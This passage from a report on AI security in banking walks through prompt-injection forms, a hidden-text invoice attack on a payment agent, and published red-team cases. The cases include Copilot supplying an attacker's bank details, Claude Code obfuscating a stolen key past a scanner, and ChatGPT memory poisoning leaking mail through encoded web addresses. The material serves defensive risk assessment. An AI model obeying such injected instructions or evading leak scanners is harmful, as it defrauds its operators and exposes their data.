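The noise reduces accuracy, especially for small groups. To publish a count of defaults with ε = 1, a bank can add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. That hardly matters for 200 defaults across the country, but it can hide the single default at a small branch. Training a model is harder because the software uses the data at every step. It typically caps each record's influence on a step and then adds noise to the total. This reduces accuracy most for rare cases, which a fraud model depends on. In Nayak's simulation of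 federated learning, noise also undid most of the benefit of trimmed averaging.

Differential privacy is the only control here that sets a mathematical limit on membership inference, and it also restricts reconstruction of individual records. It does not stop a rival from copying the model's general behaviour or protect a merger agreement held in a prompt store.

### Limits on access and queries

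For model theft, FS-ISAC recommends limiting access and reviewing logs. It lists rate limits only under denial of service, although they also slow extraction. The 2026 campaigns show that per-account limits achieve little. In OpenAI's case, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts over two days, an average of four each, and no usable limit would have stopped that. Anthropic describes networks in which a new account replaces each one it bans, so reviewers have to look for similar prompts across many accounts.

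This is easier for a bank's internal assistant, because every user is an employee the bank can identify. On a public quote page, the bank could count requests by device or require applicants to prove their identity before showing an exact rate. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that queries designed to extract training data can use a lot of tokens, so an unexplained bill may also be a clue worth investigating.

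The US agencies also advise AI companies to alter their answers subtly for suspected copiers. A lender could hardly do this, since it might quote a wrong rate to a real customer. A bank could also receive altered answers itself if a supplier mistakes it for a copier. For example, a bank that sends a supplier 100,000 near-identical prompts to classify complaints shows two of the signs Anthropic looks for, high volume in a narrow area and repetitive structure. The bank should probably explain its use to the supplier in advance.

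### Protecting data before and after it leaves the firm

Redaction deletes sensitive details from a prompt. Tokenisation (unrelated to a language model's tokens) replaces them with stand-ins, such as "Customer 17" for a name, and the bank keeps a list of the originals so it can put them back into the answer. Both work well for details with a fixed format, such as card numbers. Names are harder to catch. If staff sent 50,000 prompts a day with one name in each, a filter that catches 99% of names would still miss 500 a day. Even with the name removed, the remaining facts can identify somebody, as with "the only dentist in the village, who has missed three mortgage payments".

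Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. A bank can use them to train or test models without sharing customers' files, but they can still leak information about the real records. *MIDST*, a 2025 research contest, tested this on a Czech bank's data. The organisers trained synthetic data generators on samples of 20,000 transactions, and contestants tried to infer which transactions were in those samples (*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*, 2026). *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025) reports that attacks designed for image generators were ineffective, but that a method built for tables did much better by measuring the generator's errors under different random noise. A bank should therefore test synthetic data against such attacks before releasing them, and avoid releasing the generator.

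If the supplier keeps no prompts, nobody can steal them from it later. The bank usually has to trust the supplier's word on this, and it may need its own record of what staff asked, in which case it still has a prompt store to protect. Where the supplier does keep prompts, FS-ISAC suggests encrypting them with keys that the bank manages. A thief who copies the files then can't read them, and the bank can withdraw the key. But the supplier's software has to decrypt a conversation to continue it, so an intruder who controls that software can read the conversation too. In the OpenAI case, the attackers got a system that could decrypt the text to do so for them, without breaking the encryption.

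### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) would close that gap. The bank encrypts its prompt, the supplier runs the model on the encrypted data without decrypting it, and only the bank can read the result. In 2024, FS-ISAC listed FHE in the same table as redaction among its controls for privacy leakage, but FHE is much less practical than redaction for large models.

The usual scheme for language models can only add, multiply and rearrange encrypted numbers, so engineers have to approximate the model's other operations with these three. Each multiplication also uses up some of a limited capacity for further multiplications, which a slow step called bootstrapping has to restore repeatedly.

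| Work | Model and task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) | Llama-3-8B, reading 128 tokens | One H100 chip | 366 seconds |
| You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE* | Llama-3-8B, reading 128 tokens | One H100 chip | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | The same | Eight H100 chips | 25.3 seconds |
| Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* | GPT-2 small, writing one token | One H100 chip | 544 seconds |

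The Llama results are impressive, and the time on one chip fell by almost three-quarters between September and November 2026. But these times cover reading a prompt of 128 tokens, or about 100 words, not writing a full answer. To get a full answer, the bank's computer would have to decrypt each new token and send it back. Kanpak and Unat removed that exchange by keeping the whole process on the server. At their speed, a 100-token answer from GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, would take about 16 hours, including more than an hour to read the prompt.

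In Fan and colleagues' FHE set-up, the supplier still learns the length of the prompt, and the privacy guarantee assumes that the supplier follows the agreed procedure. FHE is more plausible for a small credit model that mostly adds and multiplies. For now, a bank that can't let a supplier see its prompts would do better to run an open model on its own machines.

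## Attacks on deployed language models and agents

A bank that runs an open model on its own machines keeps its prompts away from suppliers, but the model may be easier to manipulate. FS-ISAC rates the inherent risk of prompt injection as medium for models that a supplier manages and patches, and high for self-hosted open models. It rates the risk of leaking sensitive data as high for the supplier-managed models and medium for the self-hosted ones. Anyone can also download an open model and practise on an exact copy before attacking the bank's.

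Prompt injection is possible in both cases because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. It has learned to put the bank's instructions first only from examples, and unusual wording can fall outside what it learned. FINOS (2026) adds that an attacker typically needs no special privileges. If an assistant reads incoming email, anyone who has the address can attempt an injection.

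### Forms of prompt injection

FS-ISAC separates these five forms and suggests different controls for them.

| Form | How it works | Banking example | A control FS-ISAC suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The attacker types the text | A customer gets a chatbot to reveal its standing instructions | Detection at the application's input and output |
| Indirect | The model reads the text in outside material | A supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction | User approval before a task runs |
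| Stored | The text waits in a database that the model searches | Somebody plants an instruction in the staff manual's index | Cleaning text before it enters the index |
| Database injection | Other software turns the text into a database command | A question about one client returns everyone's records | Fixed queries with blanks for values |
| Code execution | Other software runs code that the text contains or requests | A spreadsheet assistant runs a malicious script | Detection at the application's input and output |

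The first three rows describe how the text arrives, and the last two describe what other software then does with it. One attack can therefore belong in two rows, such as a hidden instruction in an invoice that makes an assistant run a script.

The word "jailbreak" causes similar confusion. FINOS uses it as another name for direct injection, while FS-ISAC uses it only when the model keeps ignoring its safeguards without being tricked again. Two banks that count jailbreaks will get different totals if each uses a different definition.

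### What attackers want from indirect injection

In a direct attack, the attacker is usually the user. With indirect injection, the attacker can also reach somebody else's assistant, and FS-ISAC lists four goals:

- **Availability:** The assistant becomes slow or useless. The injected text might order a long task before every answer, or forbid the use of a tool.
- **Integrity:** The user gets wrong information, such as a summary that contradicts the document.
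- **Privacy:** Information reaches somebody who shouldn't have it. For example, the assistant's answer might include an invisible image whose web address contains the user's conversation, so that the user's software sends the conversation out when it loads the image.
- **Abuse:** The assistant works for the attacker, perhaps by recommending a fraudulent website as trustworthy.

Fortune (2025) reported an example of the privacy goal. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. The flaw let an attacker access sensitive information by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

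A redirected payment doesn't fit neatly under any of the four goals. Integrity is the closest because the attack involves false information, but FS-ISAC's definitions mostly concern what a chatbot tells its user, while an agent can also act on false information.

### From an emailed invoice to a payment

Consider again the agent that reads emailed invoices and drafts payments for an employee to approve.

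1. A criminal emails a £20,000 invoice in the name of the bank's cleaning company. White lettering on the white page tells any software reading it to use a different bank account.
2. The bank's software extracts the text from the file, which removes the colours. The hidden sentence reaches the model looking the same as the rest of the invoice.
3. The model requests a ledger lookup, and the ledger returns the cleaning company's real account. The model now has two account numbers, and the hidden sentence tips the choice towards the criminal's.
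4. The model requests a draft payment to that account. The payment software checks only whether the agent may create drafts, which it may.
5. The model writes a note for the employee, stating that the account matches the supplier's latest invoice. The note is accurate.
6. The employee recognises the supplier, finds the amount normal and approves the payment.

The agent had permission for everything it did, and nobody stole a password. Security specialists call this kind of agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of somebody who has none. Ordinary access controls don't catch this because they check which program made a request, not whose text prompted it. An investigator would also struggle to identify the source of that text from a log of the agent's actions alone, so the bank should also keep the original file and the exact prompt.

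Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes a similar case from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. An attacker sends an email containing the attacker's own bank details and injected instructions that tell Copilot how to present them. The attacker words the email to match a question about a vendor's bank details, and Copilot's search index includes received emails. When an employee asks Copilot for the vendor's details, it gives the attacker's account and cites a legitimate-looking file, and the employee pays into that account.

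This was a demonstration, although Zenity Labs' description could be mistaken for an account of a real theft. *AI Red Teaming* (Torkura, 2025) says Zenity's researchers carried it out in August 2024 as a red-team exercise, a staged attack that tests defences. Fortune (2024) reported that it didn't require access to anybody's email account. This is good evidence that a widely used assistant could give out false bank details, but it doesn't show how often criminals have tried this.

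Copilot also had no power to pay anyone in this case. A bank that gives its assistant no access to the payment system removes the draft in step 4, but it can still lose money if employees trust what the assistant tells them. The false citation makes them more likely to trust it, especially if they check that an answer has a source but don't open the source.

### Excessive agency

The same hidden sentence can cause a minor nuisance or a large loss, depending on what the assistant may do.

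| What the assistant may do | Worst likely result of the invoice attack |
|---|---|
| Summarise invoices | A misleading summary |
| Draft payments for approval | £20,000 lost if the employee misses the change |
| Pay up to £500 at a time and £2,000 a day without approval | £2,000 lost each day until somebody notices |
| Pay any invoice without approval | The whole balance that the agent can draw on |
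| Edit the supplier ledger | Genuine payments go to the criminal, including those that staff make by hand |

Excessive agency can mean too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. An agent meant only to draft payments has an excessive function if it can also edit the ledger. It has excessive permissions if it can draw on every account the bank owns when it needs only one. It has too much autonomy if it can send large payments without a person's approval.

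Agents can cause harm without an attacker. FINOS describes a customer service agent that gains access to payment software and makes transfers because it misinterprets customers' requests. Agents also call other software directly, whereas employees work through screens, so a rule that a bank enforces only by leaving a button off the screen doesn't restrict an agent.

Read-only access can be excessive too. An agent might combine several permitted lookups into a customer profile that no single employee is supposed to see.

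### Plug-ins and unchecked output

A plug-in gives a language model an extra tool or source of data. FS-ISAC rates the inherent risk of insecure plug-ins as high. It recommends checking their inputs, requiring authorisation, auditing their network connections and avoiding chains in which one plug-in feeds another.

Many agents now connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. FINOS warns that a compromised MCP server could supply false market prices or approve every customer identity check. Even a model that ignored every injected instruction would still use a false exchange rate, so the bank needs a second source for important values.

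Skills are riskier in some ways. These are packages of instructions and scripts that people share and install, mainly in coding assistants. According to FINOS, the instructions go straight into the most privileged part of the prompt, and the scripts run with the user's full rights on the user's computer. Authors can also hide instructions in invisible characters. A reviewer using an ordinary editor would miss them, so the bank should also scan the raw characters.

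A model's output can also cause harm. Suppose a manager asks an assistant which of her clients are behind on their loans, and the model writes a database query to find out. If the software runs any query the model writes, an injected instruction could make the model write one that fetches another manager's clients or deletes records.

FS-ISAC recommends parameterised queries, in which a programmer writes the query in advance and leaves a blank for an input such as the manager's staff number. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, never as a command. This works well for predictable questions but doesn't help if the model has to write the whole query. In that case, the bank can give the assistant a read-only login limited to that manager's clients.

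Software that runs model-written code needs isolation that covers every tool. MITRE ATLAS records a test of Claude Code Action, which lets Anthropic's Claude respond to events in a code repository. The developers had removed passwords and keys from the isolated environment where its commands could run, but a separate file-reading tool worked outside that environment. Researchers planted text in the repository that led Claude to read an access key with this tool. Claude then wrote out the key without its recognisable opening characters, so GitHub's scanner for leaked keys missed it. Better scanning might catch that trick, but keeping the key where the agent can't read it would be safer.

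### Memory and messages between agents

In November 2025, FINOS added six pairs of agent risks and mitigations in version 2 of the AIGF. FINOS (2025) presented them as a response to language models that make decisions and act on live systems. The six pairs appear to be these entries in the current catalogue.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example based on FINOS's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation bypass | An agent acts outside its intended authority | A loan agent skips an income check |
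| Tool chain manipulation | Malicious input changes which tools an agent uses, their order or the values it gives them | An agent pays an account that the attacker chose |
| MCP server compromise | An outside server supplies false data or functions | An identity check always reports success |
| State persistence poisoning | Malicious instructions stay in an agent's memory | An agent approves every payment to certain accounts |
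| Multi-agent trust boundary violation | One compromised agent misleads others | A fraud agent clears bad payments for a payment agent |
| Credential harvesting | An agent searches for passwords and keys | An agent collects logins for trading systems |

The invoice attack is a case of tool chain manipulation. The entries describe possible attacks without estimating how often they occur, so a bank can use them to plan tests but not to set priorities.

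In 2024, FS-ISAC described an attack it calls recursive prompt injection, in which one model's output contains an instruction for another. If a document-reading agent passes free text from an invoice to a payment agent, an instruction in the invoice can be passed along too, and the payment agent may give it more weight because it comes from inside the bank. Passing only fixed fields, such as a supplier number and an amount, blocks the instruction but doesn't correct a false supplier number or amount.

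A second model that checks the first may add less protection than it seems to. Suppose each model fails on 5% of malicious invoices. If their mistakes were independent, 0.25% would get past both. But if both use the same underlying model and read the same text, they will probably fail on many of the same invoices, and the share that gets past both could be close to 5%. A checker that compares the first model's draft with the ledger and never reads the invoice would be more independent.

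Memory lets an attack continue after the conversation in which it began. MITRE ATLAS describes researchers who emailed hidden instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. ChatGPT stored "memories" with instructions to retain sensitive information and act for the attacker in later conversations. It then collected material from the mailbox and leaked it by opening a series of web addresses, each encoding one character and its position. The requests came from OpenAI's computers, so an employer monitoring its own network wouldn't have seen them.

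Companies already use a milder version of such attacks for marketing. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. The prompts are meant to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. An employee who later asks the assistant to compare insurers could get a biased answer and not know why.

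A bank can reduce the damage by keeping separate memories for separate customers and tasks, and by not letting an assistant save instructions from outside documents. The bank should also be able to erase the assistant's memory, because deleting the malicious email does not remove what the assistant has already saved from it.

### Images and sound

If a model accepts pictures or recordings, attackers can put instructions in those too. For example, a customer might send an insurer's claims assistant a photograph of a damaged car with instructions written faintly in one corner. A filter that checks only the typed message would miss them.

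The insurer could also extract and filter any writing in the photograph. This would catch faint letters, but not the small changes to images or audio that FS-ISAC also describes, which steer a model without forming words. In a compositional attack, the typed message and the picture each pass the filter for that type of media because they look harmless separately, and the instruction emerges only when the model combines them.

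FS-ISAC rates the risk for these models as high, partly because specialists understood the remedies less well than those for text-only models. The only specific control it recommends, in advice from early 2024, is to add a person to the process. A claims assistant that handles thousands of photographs a day would need further controls, such as a payout limit in the claims software, which applies whatever form the instruction takes.

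### Denial of service and runaway costs

Some denial-of-service attacks on AI are ordinary attacks on the website or servers that host it, and the usual defences apply. Others exploit the work a model does for each request. A short message can make an agent read long documents, call tools repeatedly or check the same result again and again.

Costs can rise faster than the number of steps because the software typically sends the model the whole history each time. If the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the model reads this many tokens over n steps:

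total = 5,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2

Ten steps use 95,000 tokens and 200 steps use 20.9 million, so 20 times as many steps cost 220 times as much. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, one invoice goes from about $0.29 to $63. An attacker who sends 500 such invoices could run up a bill of more than $31,000. (Many suppliers charge less for repeated text, which would lower these figures.)

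FINOS calls this "denial of wallet" and notes that it can happen without an attacker, for example when a badly limited agent makes far more requests than planned. FS-ISAC recommends request limits, per-minute token quotas and monitoring. But an agent limited to 100,000 tokens a minute could still use 144 million in a day, which would cost $432 at the same price. The bank should therefore also cap the steps in each task and the spending each day.

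A daily cap lets an attacker stop the agent for the rest of the day by using up its budget. Separate budgets for each sender or department would limit the disruption. The bank also needs a backup for important work, such as a second supplier or trained staff.

### What injection tests measure

AgentDojo, an academic test from 2024, is close to the invoice case. It gives agents 97 ordinary tasks in simulated settings, including a bank, and combines them with attackers' goals to produce 629 security tests. In one banking task, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file where the attacker can insert text. AgentDojo measures both whether the attack succeeds and whether the agent completes the user's task, since an agent that refused everything would resist attacks but be useless. Some attacks succeeded and others failed, but the models tested are now far out of date.

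*FORCE-Bench* (2026) tests finance agents on 251 queries, some of them about accounts payable, and scores the answers against experts' responses. A high score suggests that an agent can find the right invoice, but it doesn't show whether the agent would follow malicious instructions in one.

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tests direct injection by customers seeking to profit. It pairs scenarios from 10 areas of customer service with five families of injected message and evaluates only the model's first reply. Using a single reply makes models easy to compare, but a real customer could keep trying after a refusal, so the test probably understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. On the other hand, a chatbot that agrees to an improper refund causes no loss if the refund software rejects the request.

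Even a low success rate can be a problem, because another attempt costs the attacker almost nothing. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is:

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each malicious email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 200 has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If a bank tests an agent with 300 attacks and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, since an agent with that weakness would pass such a test about 5% of the time. A real attacker may also use methods that the testers didn't think of.

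Test results for a model on its own don't transfer reliably to a bank's agent, which has different tools, documents and instructions. The bank has to test the complete system, and test it again whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Controls that recognise attacks and controls that limit them

The main controls differ in what they rely on.

| Control | What it relies on | If the model obeys the attacker | Main weakness |
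|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on input and output | Recognising the attack | The output filter has one more chance to catch it | New wording and false alarms |
| Prompt wording and markers | The model's training | The control has already failed | No guarantee |
| Least privilege | Accurate permission settings | The agent lacks the functions to do more | Permissions grow as staff add tasks |
| Separate credentials | Other software holding the keys | The model can't reveal a key it never received | The agent can still misuse the tools it has |
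| Payee checks outside the model | A reliable supplier list | The payment software refuses an unknown account | First payments to new suppliers |
| Spending limits | Correct counting by other software | The loss has a ceiling | Honest work can hit the limit |
| Human approval | A person's attention | Somebody can still say no | Volume and habit |

FS-ISAC warns that blocking specific wordings is unlikely to work because attackers can easily switch to others. They can rephrase an instruction, translate it, encode it or split it into pieces. Adaptive attackers, who study a defence and adjust to it, have beaten most published filters.

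False alarms also limit how strict a filter can be. If a bank receives 10,000 emails a day and its filter wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones, staff have to review about 100 a day, perhaps to find a single attack. Filters are still useful because they stop crude attacks with little effort and can alert the bank to attempted attacks. But the bank shouldn't give an agent more authority just because the filter is good.

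The controls in the lower rows don't depend on detecting the attack. In the invoice case, the payment software would refuse any account number that a person hadn't confirmed, as long as the agent couldn't edit the list of confirmed accounts. The same check would protect the employee who gets false details from Copilot, if it also covers payments people enter by hand.

New bank details have to be confirmed outside email. In a test for Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026), simulated intruders who controlled a chief executive's mailbox used Copilot to find a pending transfer of $247,500 and draft a request for new bank details in the executive's style. They didn't need prompt injection, and the message passed every authentication check because it came from the real mailbox. Barracuda sells email security, so it has an interest in alarming results,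 but the weakness is clear. Copilot could find whatever the mailbox's owner could, so limiting an assistant to its user's permissions gives little protection once somebody has taken over the account.

### The limits of human approval

Human approval works even when the model is deceived, but only if the person examines the payment. If an agent drafts 400 payments a day, checking each one for 30 seconds takes three hours and 20 minutes. If one draft in 10,000 is fraudulent, the reviewer will see one about every 25 working days and will approve thousands of good drafts in between. Most people would start approving drafts without checking them.

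FS-ISAC describes automation bias, a tendency to prefer automated results regardless of their error rates. FINOS adds that people who credit an AI system with human expertise may accept its recommendations too readily. Attackers can exploit this trust. Some attacks in FS-ISAC's taxonomy use the assistant to persuade its user to do something, such as follow a link.

The bank could ask for careful approval less often by letting routine payments to known accounts go through within a spending limit. If only 2% of drafts involve a new or changed account, the employee has eight to check each day and can spend five minutes on each. The screen should show facts from the payment software as well as the model's summary. For instance, it could show that the account differs from the one used for the last 14 payments.

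An AI agent can save time, but it can also act faster than anyone can watch. The Financial Stability Board has warned that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Staff who supervise such an agent need automatic limits and a way to stop it.

### Delegated authority

DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator and a Cambridge initiative on regulation, treats the problem as one of delegated authority. An agent chooses intermediate steps and uses powers the firm has delegated to it, so the risk depends on its access and the controls around it as well as on the model's ability. The paper distinguishes capability, access and intended authority. The invoice agent may be able to write to any supplier and have access to the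 whole ledger, while the bank intends it only to draft payments for work that somebody ordered.

Another question in the paper is whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions, which is a useful test of the limits above. If an agent may pay up to £500 without approval, an injected instruction could make it send 40 payments of £500 to the same criminal. Each payment is permitted, but together they come to the full £20,000. A daily cap only slows this down. To check the outcome as well, the bank could add a monthly limit for each payee and match total payments against purchase orders.

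The DFSA states that the paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of its policy, so firms don't have to follow it. The paper's discussion of recovery includes completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes, which matters when somebody stops an agent mid-task. If an employee halts a run of 200 payments after 120 have gone out, the bank needs a record of those 120 that doesn't come from the agent. Without one, restarting the run could pay some suppliers twice.

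## Turning a list of threats into a set of controls

Filters, payee checks, spending limits and human approval all cost money and slow work down, so a bank has to decide which to use against which threats. FS-ISAC ends its 2024 taxonomy with 18 tables for this purpose, each covering one threat in four columns.

### The columns in FS-ISAC's tables

The threat column identifies the attack, mostly by its codes in public catalogues. The weakness column gives a code for the flaw that the attack exploits. The third column lists controls, and the fourth rates the inherent risk as low, medium or high, often with a short reason. There is no column for residual risk, which FS-ISAC leaves to each firm because it depends on what the firm uses the model for, how the model connects to other systems and which controls the firm already has.

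Most of the codes come from five catalogues. OWASP publishes one and MITRE maintains the other four.

| Catalogue | What it lists |
|---|---|
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | Types of flaw in software and hardware |
| CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) | General methods of exploiting such flaws |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | The ten risks that OWASP's volunteers consider most serious |
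| ATT&CK | What attackers do in real intrusions |
| ATLAS | What attackers do to AI systems, from real cases and demonstrations |

Codes are useful because a bank's tools already use them. Code scanners often label their findings with CWE numbers, and many monitoring teams tag their alerts with ATT&CK numbers. A bank that has the right codes for a threat can quickly find the relevant scanners and alerts.

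This is what FS-ISAC gives for prompt injection:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | CAPEC-242, code injection; OWASP LLM01, prompt injection; ATT&CK T1221, template injection |
| Weakness | CWE-94, improper control of generation of code |
| Controls on what goes in | Filter hostile prompts; train detectors on known attacks; clean text before it enters the document index; mark clearly where each part of the prompt begins and ends |
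| Controls on the model | Train it on data that suit the use and the users |
| Controls on what comes out | Test the output for security flaws; compare it with the instructions; use parameterised queries; ask the user before running a task; have a person check the output |
| Controls around the system | Limit access by role; run red-team exercises |
| Inherent risk | Medium for models that a supplier manages and patches; high for open models that the bank runs |

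(FS-ISAC lists the 12 controls without grouping them.)

Only the OWASP code is a close match. In ATT&CK, template injection involves documents, such as Word files, that fetch malicious content through a template when opened. A bank that followed this code would check its Office settings, which do nothing to protect a language model. FS-ISAC gives no ATLAS code, although ATLAS has one for prompt injection (AML.T0051). CWE has since added a closer entry, CWE-1427, for software that fails to neutralise input to a language model's prompt.

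Other tables have worse mismatches. For malicious code written by a language model, FS-ISAC lists sensible controls, such as scanning the code before use, but repeats the phishing codes from the previous table. A bank that loaded these tables into a database and searched for defences against phishing would find code scanning among the results. For evasion, FS-ISAC gives the ATLAS codes for poisoned training data and denial of service. For leaks of sensitive data, one of its codes is CWE-1243, which describes a hardware flaw that exposes secrets while engineers debug a chip.

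A code's meaning can also change between editions of a list. In FS-ISAC's tables, LLM06 means disclosure of sensitive information, but in OWASP's 2025 list it means excessive agency. The bank should therefore record the edition of each list alongside the code.

### The invoice attack, from threat to evidence

A bank could apply the prompt-injection table to the invoice attack, in which hidden text in an emailed invoice leads an agent to draft a £20,000 payment to a criminal's account.

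The threat is indirect prompt injection. The bank should also write down who can attempt it, which in this case is anyone who knows the email address for invoices.

CWE-94 is a misleading description of the weakness because the invoice contains no code. The system has two weaknesses. The model may treat text in an invoice as an instruction, and nobody knows how to fix that completely. The payment software also accepts any account number the agent gives it, which is an ordinary design flaw that the bank's programmers can fix. If the bank recorded only the first weakness, it might conclude that it had to wait for better models.

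Next, the bank goes through the 12 controls. Seven of them do little in this case:

- Parameterised queries protect a database, and this attack doesn't use one.
- Cleaning the document index doesn't help because the invoice goes straight to the model.
- Limiting access by role restricts employees, while the criminal reaches the model by email.
- Security tests on the output look for malicious code, and a draft payment contains none.
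- Comparing the output with the instructions may find nothing wrong, since the bank told the agent to draft a payment for the invoice and it did.
- Training the model is mostly the supplier's job.
- Red-team exercises find failures but don't stop attacks.

The other five controls are filtering, detection, marking the prompt and two kinds of human approval. They all rely on a person or a program recognising the attack, or on the model following the markers. The payee check in the payment software would help most, but FS-ISAC doesn't list it, so the bank has to take it from its older fraud defences.

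Each control then needs an owner and some evidence that it works.

| Control | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming invoices | Security team | Share of newly written test attacks that it stops each month |
| Payment software refuses unconfirmed accounts | Payments technology team | A weekly test draft to an unconfirmed account, with the record of its refusal |
| Staff confirm new bank details by telephone | Head of accounts payable | A call record for every changed account |
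| An employee approves each draft | Head of accounts payable | Share of deliberately false drafts that employees reject |
| The agent can't edit the list of confirmed accounts | Manager responsible for the agent | A failed attempt to edit the list after every software update |

The owner of a control should be someone who can change it. A security team that owns the payment check but can't alter the payment software can only ask others to fix it. A test is stronger evidence than a policy document or a screenshot of a setting, because it shows what happens to a false invoice rather than what the bank intended.

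### How much risk two controls leave

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 malicious invoices for £20,000 each, and all of them would succeed if it had no controls. The inherent risk is £20 million. The bank buys two filters, each of which stops 90% of the invoices.

If the filters fail independently, the second stops 90% of the 100 invoices that get past the first. Ten get through, and the residual risk is £200,000. But if both filters miss the same 100 invoices, all 100 get through, the residual risk is £2 million, and the second filter has added nothing. For two controls with the same failure rate p, the share of attacks that gets past both is:

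share = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. With p = 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation | Invoices that pass both filters | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | £200,000 |
| 0.2 | 28 | £560,000 |
| 0.5 | 55 | £1.1 million |
| 1 | 100 | £2 million |

Filters from different companies can still miss the same attacks. Both companies may have started from the same open model or trained their filters on the same public collections of attacks. Both filters might then miss an instruction in Welsh, or one that looks like an ordinary payment term. Separate test reports wouldn't reveal this, because each would show a 90% success rate however many misses the filters shared. The bank has to send the same test invoices through both filters and count how many get past both.

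The payee check probably adds more than a third filter would, because it depends on a list of accounts and not on the wording of the invoice. Suppose criminals get a false account confirmed in 1% of cases, whether or not the filters catch the invoice. Even if the filters always fail together, only about one of the 100 remaining invoices leads to a payment, and the residual risk falls from £2 million to £20,000. The true figure might be higher, since a criminal prepared enough to deceive the person making the telephone check may also write a more convincing invoice. First payments to new suppliers need separate treatment because the bank has no trusted telephone number for them.

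### What the inherent-risk ratings mean

For five threats, FS-ISAC's rating depends on who runs the model.

| Threat | Supplier runs the model | Bank runs an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Medium | High |
| Toxic or biased output | Medium | High |
| Leak of sensitive data or intellectual property | High | Medium |
| Leak of personal data | High | Medium |
| Tampering with messages to and from the model | Medium | Low |

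Moving the model in-house lowers three ratings and raises two. The bank can't add these changes up to decide which option is safer, because the ratings are ranks and their importance depends on the use. For a model that summarises merger documents written by the bank's own staff, leakage is the main concern, which favours running it in-house. For one that answers emails from the public and sees nothing confidential, injection matters more, and a supplier's defences may be worth having.

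The invoice agent faces both injection and leakage risks, since it reads outsiders' text and has access to supplier records. The bank's payee check limits the damage from injection wherever the model runs, but the bank can do little about the security of prompts stored by a model supplier. This is a fair argument for running this agent on an in-house model, if the bank has the hardware and a good enough open model. The leakage rating applies to models that several organisations share, so a dedicated model from a supplier might be a compromise.

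The rating for training-data poisoning is harder to defend. FS-ISAC rates it low for general-purpose models from suppliers, and its only explanation is that detecting such attacks may be computationally infeasible. But if a bank can't detect poisoning, it should be less confident that the model is clean, which is a reason to rate the threat higher or as "unknown". Later experiments by Souly and colleagues also weaken another argument FS-ISAC could have made for a low rating, that large models are too difficult to poison.

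FS-ISAC rates hallucination as medium without fact-checking and low with it. Because fact-checking is a control, the low rating is a residual risk. A bank that treats it as the risk before controls can count fact-checking twice. Suppose an assistant gives 200 wrong answers a month and fact-checking catches 80% of them, leaving 40. If the bank starts from those 40 and applies the 80% reduction again, it will expect only eight.

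Two other ratings have the same problem. The medium rating for prompt injection depends on the supplier patching its model, and the low rating for malicious code depends on the bank testing code before running it. The bank could avoid double counting by rating every threat as if no controls were in place and recording the effect of each control separately.

### The threats without a table

Twelve of FS-ISAC's 15 threats have at least one table. The three without one include ethics and a break-in at a model provider. The omission of ethics matters little because FS-ISAC defines it so vaguely. For a break-in at a provider, the tables on leakage include controls for prompts that the provider stores.

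The absence of excessive agency matters more. It appears only as an OWASP code in the tables for multi-modal models and for co-pilots, the assistants that help programmers write code. The controls there include adding a person to the process and removing passwords from source code. None of them restricts which tools an agent can use or how much it can spend. A bank could write the missing table itself:

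| Threat | Weakness | Controls | Inherent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM06 (2025 list), excessive agency | CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges | Remove tools that the task doesn't need; restrict which accounts and records the agent can reach; cap spending; refuse unconfirmed accounts | Low if the agent only summarises invoices; high if it can make payments or edit the supplier ledger |

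### Crosswalks to general control catalogues

A crosswalk links the entries of one framework to those of another. It can save a bank from building new controls for AI when it already has suitable ones under another name. In the *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), NIST staff told participants that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for any other software.

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, link threats to AI with SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies generally use. They work at MITRE and wrote the guide because NIST had not yet adapted its catalogue to AI. They take their classification of attacks from ATLAS. For each threat or concern, they look for suitable controls in four parts of the system:

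- the environment, meaning networks, computers and storage
- the platform, meaning the operating system and other software
- the model
- the data for training and tuning it

One control can require different work in each part. The least privilege control in SP 800-53 (AC-6) limits people and programs to the access they need. In the environment, the bank would restrict who can log in to the servers. On the platform, it would restrict which tools the payment agent can call. For the model, it would restrict who can replace the model file, and for the data, who can edit the training records. If the bank restricted only server logins and marked AC-6 as complete, the agent could still edit the supplier ledger.

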